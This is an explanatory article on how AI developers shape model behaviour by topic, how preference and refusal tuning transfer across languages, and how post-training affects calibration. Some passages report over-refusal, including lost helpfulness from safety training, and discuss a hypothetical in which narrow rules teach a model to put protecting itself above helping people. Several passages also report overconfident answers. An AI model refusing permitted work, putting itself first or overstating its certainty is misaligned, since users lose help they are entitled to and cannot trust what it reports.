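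OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the strongly conservative one, the user claims that the country is "being invaded" and asks why the government doesn't use the military. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

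On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal prompts caused more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most people aren't asking about politics, so that figure is of little use for judging the answers to someone who asks about immigration.

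OpenAI explains its measurement in detail but doesn't describe a training method. It says it wanted an evaluation it could use to "test and train" its models and make targeted fixes, so it probably does train on politics in some form. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* adds that the company held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum.

Neither company's test measures calibration. Anthropic counts acknowledgements of opposing views by looking for qualifications such as "however" and "although". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, in Anthropic's chat product, 75.8% of the model's political answers included these acknowledgements, compared with 59.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures can't show whether the qualifications appear where the model is more likely to be wrong.

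### Self-harm and emotional distress

Anthropic trains every Claude model to recognise signs of distress, respond with care, and point people towards helplines, professionals or friends and family. Its cards describe this aim but not the training data or rewards used. They describe the tests in much more detail.

Some tests use a single message. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describes three kinds of messages: those that show clear risk, harmless ones about subjects such as suicide prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as requests for fiction. Recent models handle the clear cases well. Even without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.3% of the risky messages and refused none of the harmless ones.

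Longer conversations are much harder. Anthropic's policy experts write a description of a user, including the person's aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Fable 5.1 passed 60% of these conversations without a system prompt and 94% with the one used in Anthropic's chat product. For Opus 5 in July, the figures were 69% and 90%. Because the sample is small, the 60% has a margin of error of 14 points either way. Fable's apparent improvement on Mythos 5's 54% could therefore easily be chance, but the gap between 60% and 94% is too large to be.

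Much of the tuning for this topic therefore comes from written instructions. Without them, Opus 5 tended to give long answers to people in crisis, speculate about diagnoses and suggest less harmful substitutes for self-harm, a practice that clinicians dispute and research has not shown to work. Anthropic added instructions to keep answers concise where appropriate, to stop suggesting techniques that involve physical discomfort and to remember that Claude cannot diagnose. It had made similar fixes for Mythos 5 and said then that it was working to address the problems in training for later models. The September results suggest that training still hasn't closed the gap. Anthropic urges developers to add their own safeguards, but a company that builds a companionship app on the API without such instructions would get something closer to the 60% model.

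OpenAI has described its training on this topic a little more openly. In October 2025, it reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating models' responses and advising on how models should behave. OpenAI turned this advice into detailed guides and did further post-training. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 91% score mostly shows that the model follows OpenAI's guide. OpenAI hasn't published the training examples, and its score can't be compared with Anthropic's because the conversations and standards differ.

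More recent models haven't clearly improved on OpenAI's own measures. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found no gain over the previous model on the company's tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. He objects that these tests only check whether an answer breaks company policy, when the important question is whether it helps the person. His criticism of the tests seems right to me, though helpfulness is far harder to grade.

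Eating disorders show why general preferences for helpfulness aren't enough for some topics. A rater comparing two answers about dieting would probably prefer the one with an exact calorie target, but specialists in eating disorders advise against drawing attention to such numbers. Opus 5 often went against that advice by calculating calorie totals or body mass index to persuade people that they were eating too little. Anthropic's system prompt now includes an instruction to avoid precise figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating.

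### Health

Health differs from the other two topics because many questions have a correct answer, and confidence can matter as much as tone. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, tests both. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria for grading the final answer in each. A criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

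$$s = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,p_i}{\sum_i \max(p_i, 0)}$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child but leaves out the child's weight. Under the criteria, an answer might earn 8 points for asking about the weight and 4 for naming symptoms that need a doctor, and lose 6 for stating one dose as if it suited every child. An answer that asks about the weight and names the symptoms gets 12 out of 12. One that names the symptoms but states a single dose gets (4 − 6)/12, or −17%.

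About a fifth of the conversations deal with uncertainty. Physicians sort these into conversations where more information from the user could clear up the uncertainty, where it would remain anyway, and where there is hardly any. In the paracetamol case, the model should hedge and ask a question. If the evidence on a treatment is weak, asking the user won't help, so the model should just make the uncertainty clear. If the answer is well established, hedging makes the response worse, so a model can't do well on this part by adding "consult your doctor" to everything.

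A model can hedge appropriately without being calibrated. If physicians think "probably" belongs in 100 answers and the model includes it in all of them, the model earns the points whether 90 or 50 of those diagnoses are right.

When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on it and GPT-4o scored 32%. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 did only slightly better than its predecessor. Anthropic's 2026 system cards also report results on HealthBench and on a successor, HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' own questions. Those results show that Anthropic measures its models on health, but not whether it trained them on similar conversations.

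OpenAI almost certainly does some training on health. When it announced a health feature for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times. OpenAI could use such feedback to train a reward model or to test its models, but it did not say in the announcement how much went to each.

| Topic and developer | Training the developer discloses | What the developer measures |
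|---|---|---|
| Politics, Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on written character traits | Treatment of paired prompts from opposing sides |
| Politics, OpenAI | No method described | Five kinds of bias on about 500 prompts |
| Self-harm, Anthropic | Training to recognise distress, no method described | Single messages and simulated conversations |
| Self-harm, OpenAI | Post-training guided by clinicians, examples unpublished | Difficult conversations, graded against its own standard |
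| Health, OpenAI | Physicians' feedback, with its role in training unclear | Answers graded on criteria written with physicians |

Developers also use safeguards outside the model to control some topics. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Anthropic adds stricter safeguards to Fable in biology and cybersecurity. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older model can answer instead. If Claude seems unusually cautious about viruses, the cause may be a classifier rather than training on virology.

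Developers seem to single out topics mainly for their potential harm. Anthropic's tests of harmful requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, including illegal substances, disordered eating and targeted violence. Its cards also include tests of legal work and mathematics, but those measure how well the model does the task. To answer a question about pruning roses, a model has to rely on its general training.

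### Topic rules and general principles

OpenAI's Model Spec contains both general rules and rules for specific topics. Under these rules, the model should not encourage self-harm, and it should give useful information on medical and legal questions without taking the place of a licensed professional. The rule on political questions falls under a broader principle about helping users find the truth. OpenAI used the Spec to write reference answers for its political test, then used those answers to guide the grading instructions. The test scores let OpenAI track how well each new model follows the rule.

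OpenAI writes its rules down mainly so that people can see what it intends and argue with it. If ChatGPT refuses to discuss a drug's side effects, a user can check in the rules whether OpenAI intended the refusal or the model made a mistake.

Anthropic relies more on general values. In its constitution, which describes the character and behaviour it wants from Claude, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgement. In the January 2026 version, it acknowledges that fixed rules are more predictable and harder to talk a model out of following. It still keeps its list of absolute prohibitions short, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. Helping with biological weapons is on that list.

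Its other reason is that training a model on a narrow rule may change how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that plainly doesn't help the person. Claude might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping people, and then act that way when somebody asks about a tax return. The worry is reasonable, but Anthropic offers it as an illustration and gives no experiment on that particular rule.

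The two companies' practices are more alike than their documents suggest. Anthropic's constitution allows for more specific guidelines, for example where Claude is too cautious with medical, legal or psychological advice. The system prompt for Anthropic's chat product also has many narrow rules, including one on which eating-disorder helpline to recommend after another closed, a detail that a general principle about care for the user could hardly have supplied.

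### How caution can vary without topic rules

A model may be more careful about one topic than another even if its developer has no rule for either. The general ranking of answers in the Model Spec, from best to worst, is a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the Model Spec, a model should also be more cautious where a mistake would do more damage.

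To see what follows from such a ranking, leave hedging aside and give a right answer 1 point, no answer 0 and a wrong answer $-k$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a wrong answer about a film loses 1 point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer about a drug interaction loses 9 points, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The Spec assigns no such numbers, but any rule of this kind makes a model more reluctant to answer questions about drugs than about films. The rule works well only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 95% sure about drug interactions but right 70% of the time will answer when it should decline.

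Differences in knowledge can have the same effect. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a way to train a model to decline questions it can't answer. Meta takes a passage from the pretraining text and has Llama write a factual question about it. Llama then answers the question several times without seeing the passage. It grades those answers against the passage and judges whether they are informative, since a vague answer can avoid being wrong. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama writes a refusal, and Meta uses it as training data.

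Suppose one passage gives the year in which a small town opened its railway station. Llama gets the year wrong every time, so Meta trains it to say that it doesn't know. Another passage gives the chemical formula of table salt, which Llama gets right every time, so Meta adds no refusal. If Llama consistently failed on 400 of 1,000 questions about small towns and on 50 of 1,000 about basic chemistry, the training data would contain eight times as many refusals about small towns. The trained model would probably become more cautious about small towns, even though nobody at Meta had made a list of topics.

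The method needs no human to write questions or mark answers, but if a passage is wrong, Llama may learn to decline a question that it had answered correctly. Meta therefore supplemented this general method with a small set of labelled data for sensitive topics on which false or contradictory statements are common.

The procedure also doesn't address questions the model gets right only some of the time. If Llama answers a question correctly in four of ten attempts, it isn't consistently wrong, so the procedure doesn't call for a refusal. The model may still give an answer with a 40% chance of being right in the same tone as one that is nearly certain. Training a model to decline the questions it consistently gets wrong can reduce false answers without making its confidence on the rest match its accuracy.

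### Whether anyone fits confidence by topic

Calibrating a model for a topic would take the same kind of correction as calibrating it for a language, but with graded questions about pharmacology, for example, instead of graded questions in Tamil. None of the training descriptions above includes that step for any topic, although a company could do it without telling anyone.

Developers report some findings about confidence, but mostly for the model as a whole. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently when it was unsure. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Such a change could be welcome in film trivia but dangerous in medicine, and an overall figure doesn't separate the two. Researchers outside the companies have measured calibration by subject.

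*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which a later model, Mythos 5.2, was good at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", overestimating how new its small variations on existing work were. This was a judgement about the quality of the model's scientific work, made without comparing stated probabilities with results. It gives a developer a reason to correct the model's confidence in biology, but not the numbers needed to do it.

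## Does preference tuning in a few languages carry over to the others?

Preference tuning in English usually changes how a model answers in other languages too, and adding a few more languages to the data tends to strengthen the effect. Researchers have found this for toxic language, general helpfulness and following instructions. Refusals of harmful requests carry over less reliably, and a model can't learn from English preferences how formally to address someone in Korean. Much of the evidence comes from translated data and from models used as judges, and both are less dependable outside English.

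### Why a preference can cross languages

During pretraining, a multilingual model learns to represent sentences with the same meaning in partly the same way, whatever language they are in. If preference tuning changes how the model responds to that shared representation, its behaviour can also change in languages absent from the preference data.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, studied this process for toxic language. They ran DPO on several base models with 24,576 pairs of English continuations, one toxic and one harmless. They gave the models prompts in 17 languages designed to draw out toxic text, sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For mGPT, a small multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, that share fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. If every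 prompt were equally likely to draw out toxic text, that would be a drop from about one toxic continuation in 40 to one in 630.

To find out why, they looked at the model's neurons. Part of each layer in such a model computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j g(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

where $x$ is the internal representation of the text so far and $g$ is a fixed function. Neuron $j$ becomes active when $x$ matches its pattern $k_j$, and it then adds $v_j$, which makes certain words more likely. Using English text, Li and colleagues found 36 neurons out of 196,608 that became active on toxic prompts and promoted toxic words. The words they promoted were in several languages. One neuron, for example, favoured fragments of the word "propaganda" in both English and Russian. When the researchers turned down all 36 neurons by hand, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO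 on English pairs also made these neurons less active in every language.

If shared representations are the cause, transfer should be weaker in languages whose representations are further from those of English. Li and colleagues measured this by checking how often they could find a sentence's English counterpart from its internal representation alone. Toxicity fell more in languages where this worked better, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell most in Spanish, Dutch and their close relatives, and changed least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Those four languages had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data, which could also explain the difference.

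The effect was smaller in larger models. The figure fell from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya 23, both with 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues think the effect was smaller because they trained fewer than 2% of the parameters in those models. They didn't analyse toxicity specific to one culture, and their scoring tool covered no low-resource languages.

### How many languages the preference data needs

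In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) used the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model to test general helpfulness, a broader goal than avoiding abuse. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the model's other 22 languages and collected two answers to each. They used a reward model from Cohere to select the better one. They compared DPO with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model generates two new answers to each prompt during training and the algorithm favours the one with the higher reward.

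GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned model's answers with those of the original Aya 23. It could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement.

| Languages in the preference data | Prompts | DPO, wins and losses | RLOO, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 50,000 | 43.3% and 40.6% | 46.4% and 38.9% |
| Five | 50,000 | 43.8% and 39.1% | 54.4% and 35.8% |
| All 23 | 50,000 | 47.0% and 37.1% | 54.0% and 38.0% |
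| All 23 | 230,000 | 50.2% and 39.0% | 53.4% and 37.0% |

With RLOO, most of the benefit came from expanding the preference data from one language to five. In languages missing from that data, the win rate rose from 46.3% with English alone to 54.9% with five languages. The first figure covers 22 languages and the second covers 18, but the gap is large. English improved with RLOO when only a fifth of the prompts were in English, but with DPO it got worse as the other languages took up more of the fixed 50,000 prompts.

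These languages were missing only from the preference data. Aya 23 had already gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning in all 23 languages, so the experiment doesn't show that preference tuning carries over to a language the model was barely trained on. The test also used 200 general prompts chosen to avoid cultural or geographic references, so it measured the kind of helpfulness most likely to transfer.

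A Finnish project found a smaller benefit from adding a second language. In *Got Compute, but No Data*, Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025) started with Poro 34B, a model pretrained mainly on English, Finnish and code. After supervised fine-tuning in both languages, they ran DPO on 7,221 English preference pairs, 6,037 Finnish translations of them, or both sets together. A program then checked whether the model followed instructions, such as to answer in a given format. In Finnish, the model followed 34.5% of the instructions before DPO, 36.7% after English DPO, 36.0% after Finnish DPO and 37.8% after DPO on both sets.

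Training on both languages worked best, but Zosa and colleagues call its advantage over English alone marginal. Judging from the percentages, it amounts to about nine more instructions out of roughly 780. The combined set was also nearly twice as large, so the extra examples may have mattered as much as the extra language.

### Reward models trained on English

A developer can also tune a model in many languages with a reward model trained only on English preferences. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, machine-translated 86,000 English preference examples into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained reward models on each version, starting from two multilingual models with 3 billion parameters, and tested how often each reward model scored the better of two answers higher. The English-trained reward models beat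 those trained in the test language by 3 to 4% on average.

Much of that lead came from reasoning questions, which include many programming tasks. In Chinese, the English-trained reward model based on Llama 3.2 was 26.7 points ahead on reasoning but 14 points behind on ordinary chat, where it picked the better answer 54.7% of the time, barely more than chance. Without the reasoning questions, the English-trained models would be 2 to 3 points behind on average in Chinese but still ahead in the other three languages.

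Hong and colleagues explain the English reward models' overall lead by showing that English training changed the original model's internal representations least. A simpler reason may be that the English reward models were trained on the original text, while the others were trained on machine translations of it. The experiment therefore supports English data over translated data, but it doesn't compare English data with preferences collected from Korean speakers. English-trained reward models also lose accuracy in other languages. ArmoRM, an existing one that Hong and colleagues tested, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese.

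An imperfect reward model may still be good enough. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had EuroLLM-9B and the small Tiny Aya model write 64 answers to each prompt in seven European languages. They scored the answers with a reward model whose preference training was only in English, then ran DPO on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. They argue that DPO mainly needs the reward model to rank the answers correctly. Apertus's ranked rewards also depend only on the order of the answers.

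One model judge preferred the tuned EuroLLM to the original in all seven languages, with win rates from 53.8% to 58.4%. Separate versions tuned for Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh also improved. In a different set of tests, scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not in the tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning on translated answers lowered those scores by 5 to 8 points, probably because it copies the answers, errors included, while DPO learns from the difference between two answers. All the languages in the study are European and use the Latin script, so the results don't resolve the problem with Chinese chat.

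*GRPO Beyond English* (2026) covers more distant languages. It reports on a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, with a separate training run in each of eleven languages. Much of the improvement carried over to the other languages, and English was often not the best language to train in. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali helped Chinese more than training in any other foreign language did. Swahili and Telugu gained less from training in other languages and more from training data in their own language.

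### Refusals

Preference tuning seems to transfer between languages less reliably when it teaches a model to refuse requests than when it teaches it to avoid toxic language. In 2024, Li and colleagues noted this contrast with earlier research. One plausible reason is that avoiding toxic words depends mostly on the model's output, whereas refusing requires it to identify the user's intent, perhaps in a language it handles poorly.

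Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested this in 12 European languages. They took two versions of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests and trained them with DPO on about 2,900 examples per language, each pairing a refusal with a harmful answer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that still got a harmful answer in the six languages they class as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

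| Training data | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Preference tuning in English alone removed most of the harmful answers in both models. In the larger one, it still left 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. In the smaller model, English alone did better than the full set. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English is not enough, but only the larger model supports this, and the full set had twelve times as many examples. The study covers only European languages, and even the smaller ones can be well represented online. Czech, for example, has more web pages than Korean or Arabic, so the results may overstate how well tuning carries over to Swahili.

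Reviews of languages with less text report less successful transfer. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that safety behaviour learned in high-resource languages often gets worse when it transfers to other languages, and that tuning mainly helps languages that were well represented in pretraining.

A developer also has to check whether safety training makes the model less useful. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four large open models with versions whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. They used harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer process, in English and five other languages. A model judge chose the more helpful answer. They measured the helpfulness lost to safety training in each language as the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the version without refusals.

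This loss of helpfulness was generally larger outside English. In most of the other languages, users also got weaker protection from harmful answers. Chinese users had about the same protection as English users but lost more helpfulness in most models. The safety-trained models were less helpful partly because they refused requests and partly because their answers were less detailed and less practical. At least two of the four developers had emphasised multilingual support and thorough safety training, so including other languages in the data doesn't guarantee similar results across languages.

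### Politeness and local harms

Some preferences have no English equivalent. Korean verb endings, for example, must suit the relationship between speaker and listener, and a model can't learn which endings to use from English raters' preference for the friendlier of two answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites the honorific systems of Korean and Japanese, and the gap between formal and everyday Arabic, as reasons not to assume that a standard such as "respectfulness" works the same way in every language.

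Tests can miss these errors. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) criticizes existing measures for Japanese because they combine vocabulary, grammar and formality in a single score. A model could therefore get a good score for fluent Japanese that addresses a customer like a close friend.

Reward models have similar trouble with cultural judgements. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), reward models that return only a score did well in English but, when other languages were included, generally fell behind the best models that write out a judgement. Results also varied with the kind of cultural knowledge. *CRISP* (2026) therefore proposes a reward model trained for situations where the cultural norm is unstated. For example, a reward model trained on American preferences could misrank answers about whether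 a guest should accept a gift at once or decline it first.

English safety datasets are also unlikely to cover local harms, such as a fraud that relies on one country's payment system or an insult whose literal translation is harmless. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. Within each language, the model represented the two versions similarly, but both were only weakly connected to its representation of harm in English, so better translation alone would not close the gap with English. The evidence is correlational, so it can't establish that this gap causes unsafe answers.

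### Translated data and unreliable judges

Few languages have large sets of preferences collected from their own speakers, so researchers usually translate English ones. For example, *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) describes using an OpenAI model to translate 3,000 English preference examples into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. The answer preferred in English is still marked as preferred in the Swahili version, even if Swahili speakers would disagree. *CAPO* (2025) warns that translated preference data often carry over biases and odd phrasing from the source language.

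Translation can make English transfer look better than it is. Translated training data weakens the alternative, tuning in the target language, as in Hong and colleagues' comparison, and translated tests use questions that came from English speakers. A harmful request may also become harmless or meaningless in translation, so a safe answer to it doesn't show that the model would handle a harmful request safely. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes safety data for 60 languages, therefore requires the harmful intent to survive both translation and cultural adaptation.

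*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that language models used as judges tend to favour machine-translated text over human writing, especially in under-resourced languages. In *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026), most of the models preferred machine-translated Swedish sentences to human ones in most cases. A model judge could therefore favour a model tuned on translated answers because its output sounds translated.

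Dang and colleagues tried to train against this by pairing translated answers with answers written directly in the target language. The translated answers lost 91% of the time, but they came from a weaker model, so their phrasing may not have been the main reason they lost.

Model judges are also inconsistent across languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a study by Fu and Liu in which judges assessed the same content in different languages. The judges' verdicts had an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, 0.3 would mean agreement 65% of the time. The review also reports very low agreement between a model judge and human judges in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

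Random mistakes by a judge make transfer look weaker. If a tuned model deserves to win a share $w$ of comparisons and the judge picks the wrong side with probability $e$, the measured win rate is

$$w' = (1-e)\,w + e\,(1-w)$$

Suppose the tuned model gives the better response 65% of the time in both English and Bengali. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time in English, the measured win rate would be 62%. If the same judge is wrong 30% of the time in Bengali, the measured win rate there would be 56%, and the gain over 50% would seem half as large as in English.

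Zhang and colleagues used a second judge, Magistral, which was less accurate than the first on a multilingual test (78.9% compared with 90.8%). It still preferred the tuned EuroLLM in every language, but mostly by smaller margins. For Tiny Aya, it gave the tuned model a win rate of 49.3% in Danish and 47.4% in English. Random judging errors would shrink a real gain without reversing it, though results this close to 50% could also be sampling noise. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends checking both the judge and how it is prompted in each language before relying on the results.

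### What general tuning can carry across

General preference tuning is most likely to carry over when good behaviour depends on meaning and is the same everywhere, as with avoiding abuse, answering the question asked or following a formatting instruction. Even then, the model must have learned the language well in pretraining. The evidence is good for major European languages, more mixed for Korean and Chinese, and limited for languages such as Swahili.

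A developer can expect English refusal training to help in other languages, but the Slovenian result is reason enough to test each language separately. For levels of politeness, local harms and cultural judgements, the developer needs examples from people who know the language and the place. These experiments didn't measure calibration, so they don't show whether overconfidence carries over too.

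Sometimes a small amount of data in a language is enough to get a model to answer in that language. When Zosa and colleagues did supervised fine-tuning only in English, their model answered Finnish prompts in Finnish 47% of the time. Adding about 400 translated Finnish examples raised that to 90%.

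## What does general training do to a model's confidence?

Pretraining tends to match a model's confidence to its accuracy, at least on the kinds of question that are common in its training text. Post-training usually makes the model overconfident, even when it improves accuracy. The effect can extend to languages missing from the tuning data, so a developer that never tunes a model for Yoruba may still make it overconfident in Yoruba. General repairs can remove much of this overconfidence, but researchers have mostly tested them on questions similar to those used for the repair.

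### Why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models

Pretraining only lowers the loss on the next token and includes no instruction about how confident to be. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can still produce calibration.

Suppose a base model has 70% confidence in its preferred answer on many questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would improve the model: whenever its confidence is 70%, lower the probability of every wording of that answer until the total is 60%, and raise the alternatives to match. If each question has two possible answers, the average loss on the choice between them falls from 0.696 to 0.673:

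$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 = 0.696, \qquad -0.6\log 0.6 - 0.4\log 0.4 = 0.673$$

Pretraining lowers a model's loss, so it should already have made an easy improvement like this one. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no rule of this type would lower its loss there. They have only partial proofs and experiments as evidence that pretraining makes every easy improvement.

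The rule is only easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers. To make "Paris" less likely as the capital of France, the model has to adjust even its first token, which determines whether the sentence starts with "It's" or "The capital". It therefore needs to estimate early on how likely it is to answer "Paris". That is plausible for a question about a capital city but not for a long calculation, where the result depends on steps the model hasn't yet written. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues predicted calibration for base models that answer directly. They had no reason to expect it from models that reason step by step, or from models that have been through preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

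The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained mathematics problems and two contained factual questions. The researchers measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question. They asked for the answer as a short phrase, as a full sentence or after step-by-step reasoning.

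Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident. On school problems, for example, 30 of the 50 attempts might reach the right number while the other 20 reach various wrong ones, which gives 60% confidence in an answer that is almost certainly right.

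Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, which answers a model would give and how often. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were also better calibrated. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to look for likely calibration problems in a language with few graded questions.

### The condition for rare languages and subjects

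A model can be calibrated on average and still be miscalibrated on part of the data. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore add the condition that each set of test questions must resemble a reasonably large part of the pretraining text, and that the model must have no easy way left to reduce its loss on that part. They expect exceptions where this condition fails, such as on TruthfulQA, a test about common human misconceptions.

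They don't apply the condition to languages, but it has implications for those that are rare in the training text. Suppose the error in the example above occurred only in Kinyarwanda, which makes up 0.003% of Common Crawl pages. If Kinyarwanda had the same share of the answers in the training text, correcting the error would lower the average loss by less than a millionth, so pretraining would put almost no pressure on the model to remove it. The same reasoning applies to a subject that few people write about, such as the property law of a small country.

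This is a limited inference. It removes a reason to expect calibration in rare languages, but it doesn't give a reason to expect overconfidence there. A correction that a model learns mostly from English could also carry over to rare languages, since multilingual models represent languages in partly the same way. The four datasets are all in English, so these experiments can't settle the question.

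### How preference tuning breaks the match

Preference tuning changes a model's probabilities for reasons that may have little to do with accuracy. In the objective that developers use, the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Suppose a calibrated model gives two answers 70% and 30%, the reward model scores the first one unit higher, and the KL weight $\beta$ is 0.5. After tuning, the first answer's probability is

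$$\frac{0.7\,e^{1/0.5}}{0.7\,e^{1/0.5} + 0.3} = \frac{5.17}{5.47} \approx 94.5\%$$

The model has no new knowledge about the question. If the first answer was right in 70% of such cases, it still is, and the model is now overconfident by more than 24 percentage points. A weaker penalty increases the overconfidence. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the model would give the first answer a probability of 99.998%.

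The simple rule that would correct a base model also multiplies and rescales probabilities. In pretraining, the size of the change depends on how often the answer is right, but here it depends on the reward and $\beta$. Some increase may be justified, because raters who check facts will tend to prefer true answers. But 94.5% would be correct only if a one-unit lead for the first answer were about 7.4 times as common when that answer is right as when the second one is, and the objective does not ensure that ratio.

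The tuned model also favours the winning answer more strongly than the raters do, which researchers call preference collapse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of one unit means that raters choose the first answer 73% of the time, but the tuned model gives it a probability of 94.5%, leaving little for the alternative.

Xiao and colleagues argue that this pattern extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. They examined four open models after preference tuning, chosen partly for their poor calibration, and found ECEs between 14 and 20 points. They left out the official tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B because it was decently calibrated in their tests, so how much tuning harms calibration depends on the developer's method.

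### Before and after post-training

The best-known comparison comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots confidence against accuracy for the base model and the post-trained model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 afterwards. OpenAI doesn't describe the training in enough detail to show which stage caused the increase.

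Post-training hardly changed GPT-4's ability. On a separate collection of multiple-choice exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model averaged 74.0%, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Scores on individual exams changed more. For example, the score on a chemistry olympiad exam rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, while the SAT writing score fell from 90.9% to 84.1%.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no such figures in the later model reports they reviewed, but outside researchers can still make the comparison when a developer releases both versions of a model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense did so for six open models on MMLU. They tested each post-trained model with and without its chat format, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's.

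| ECE on MMLU, in points | Base model | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
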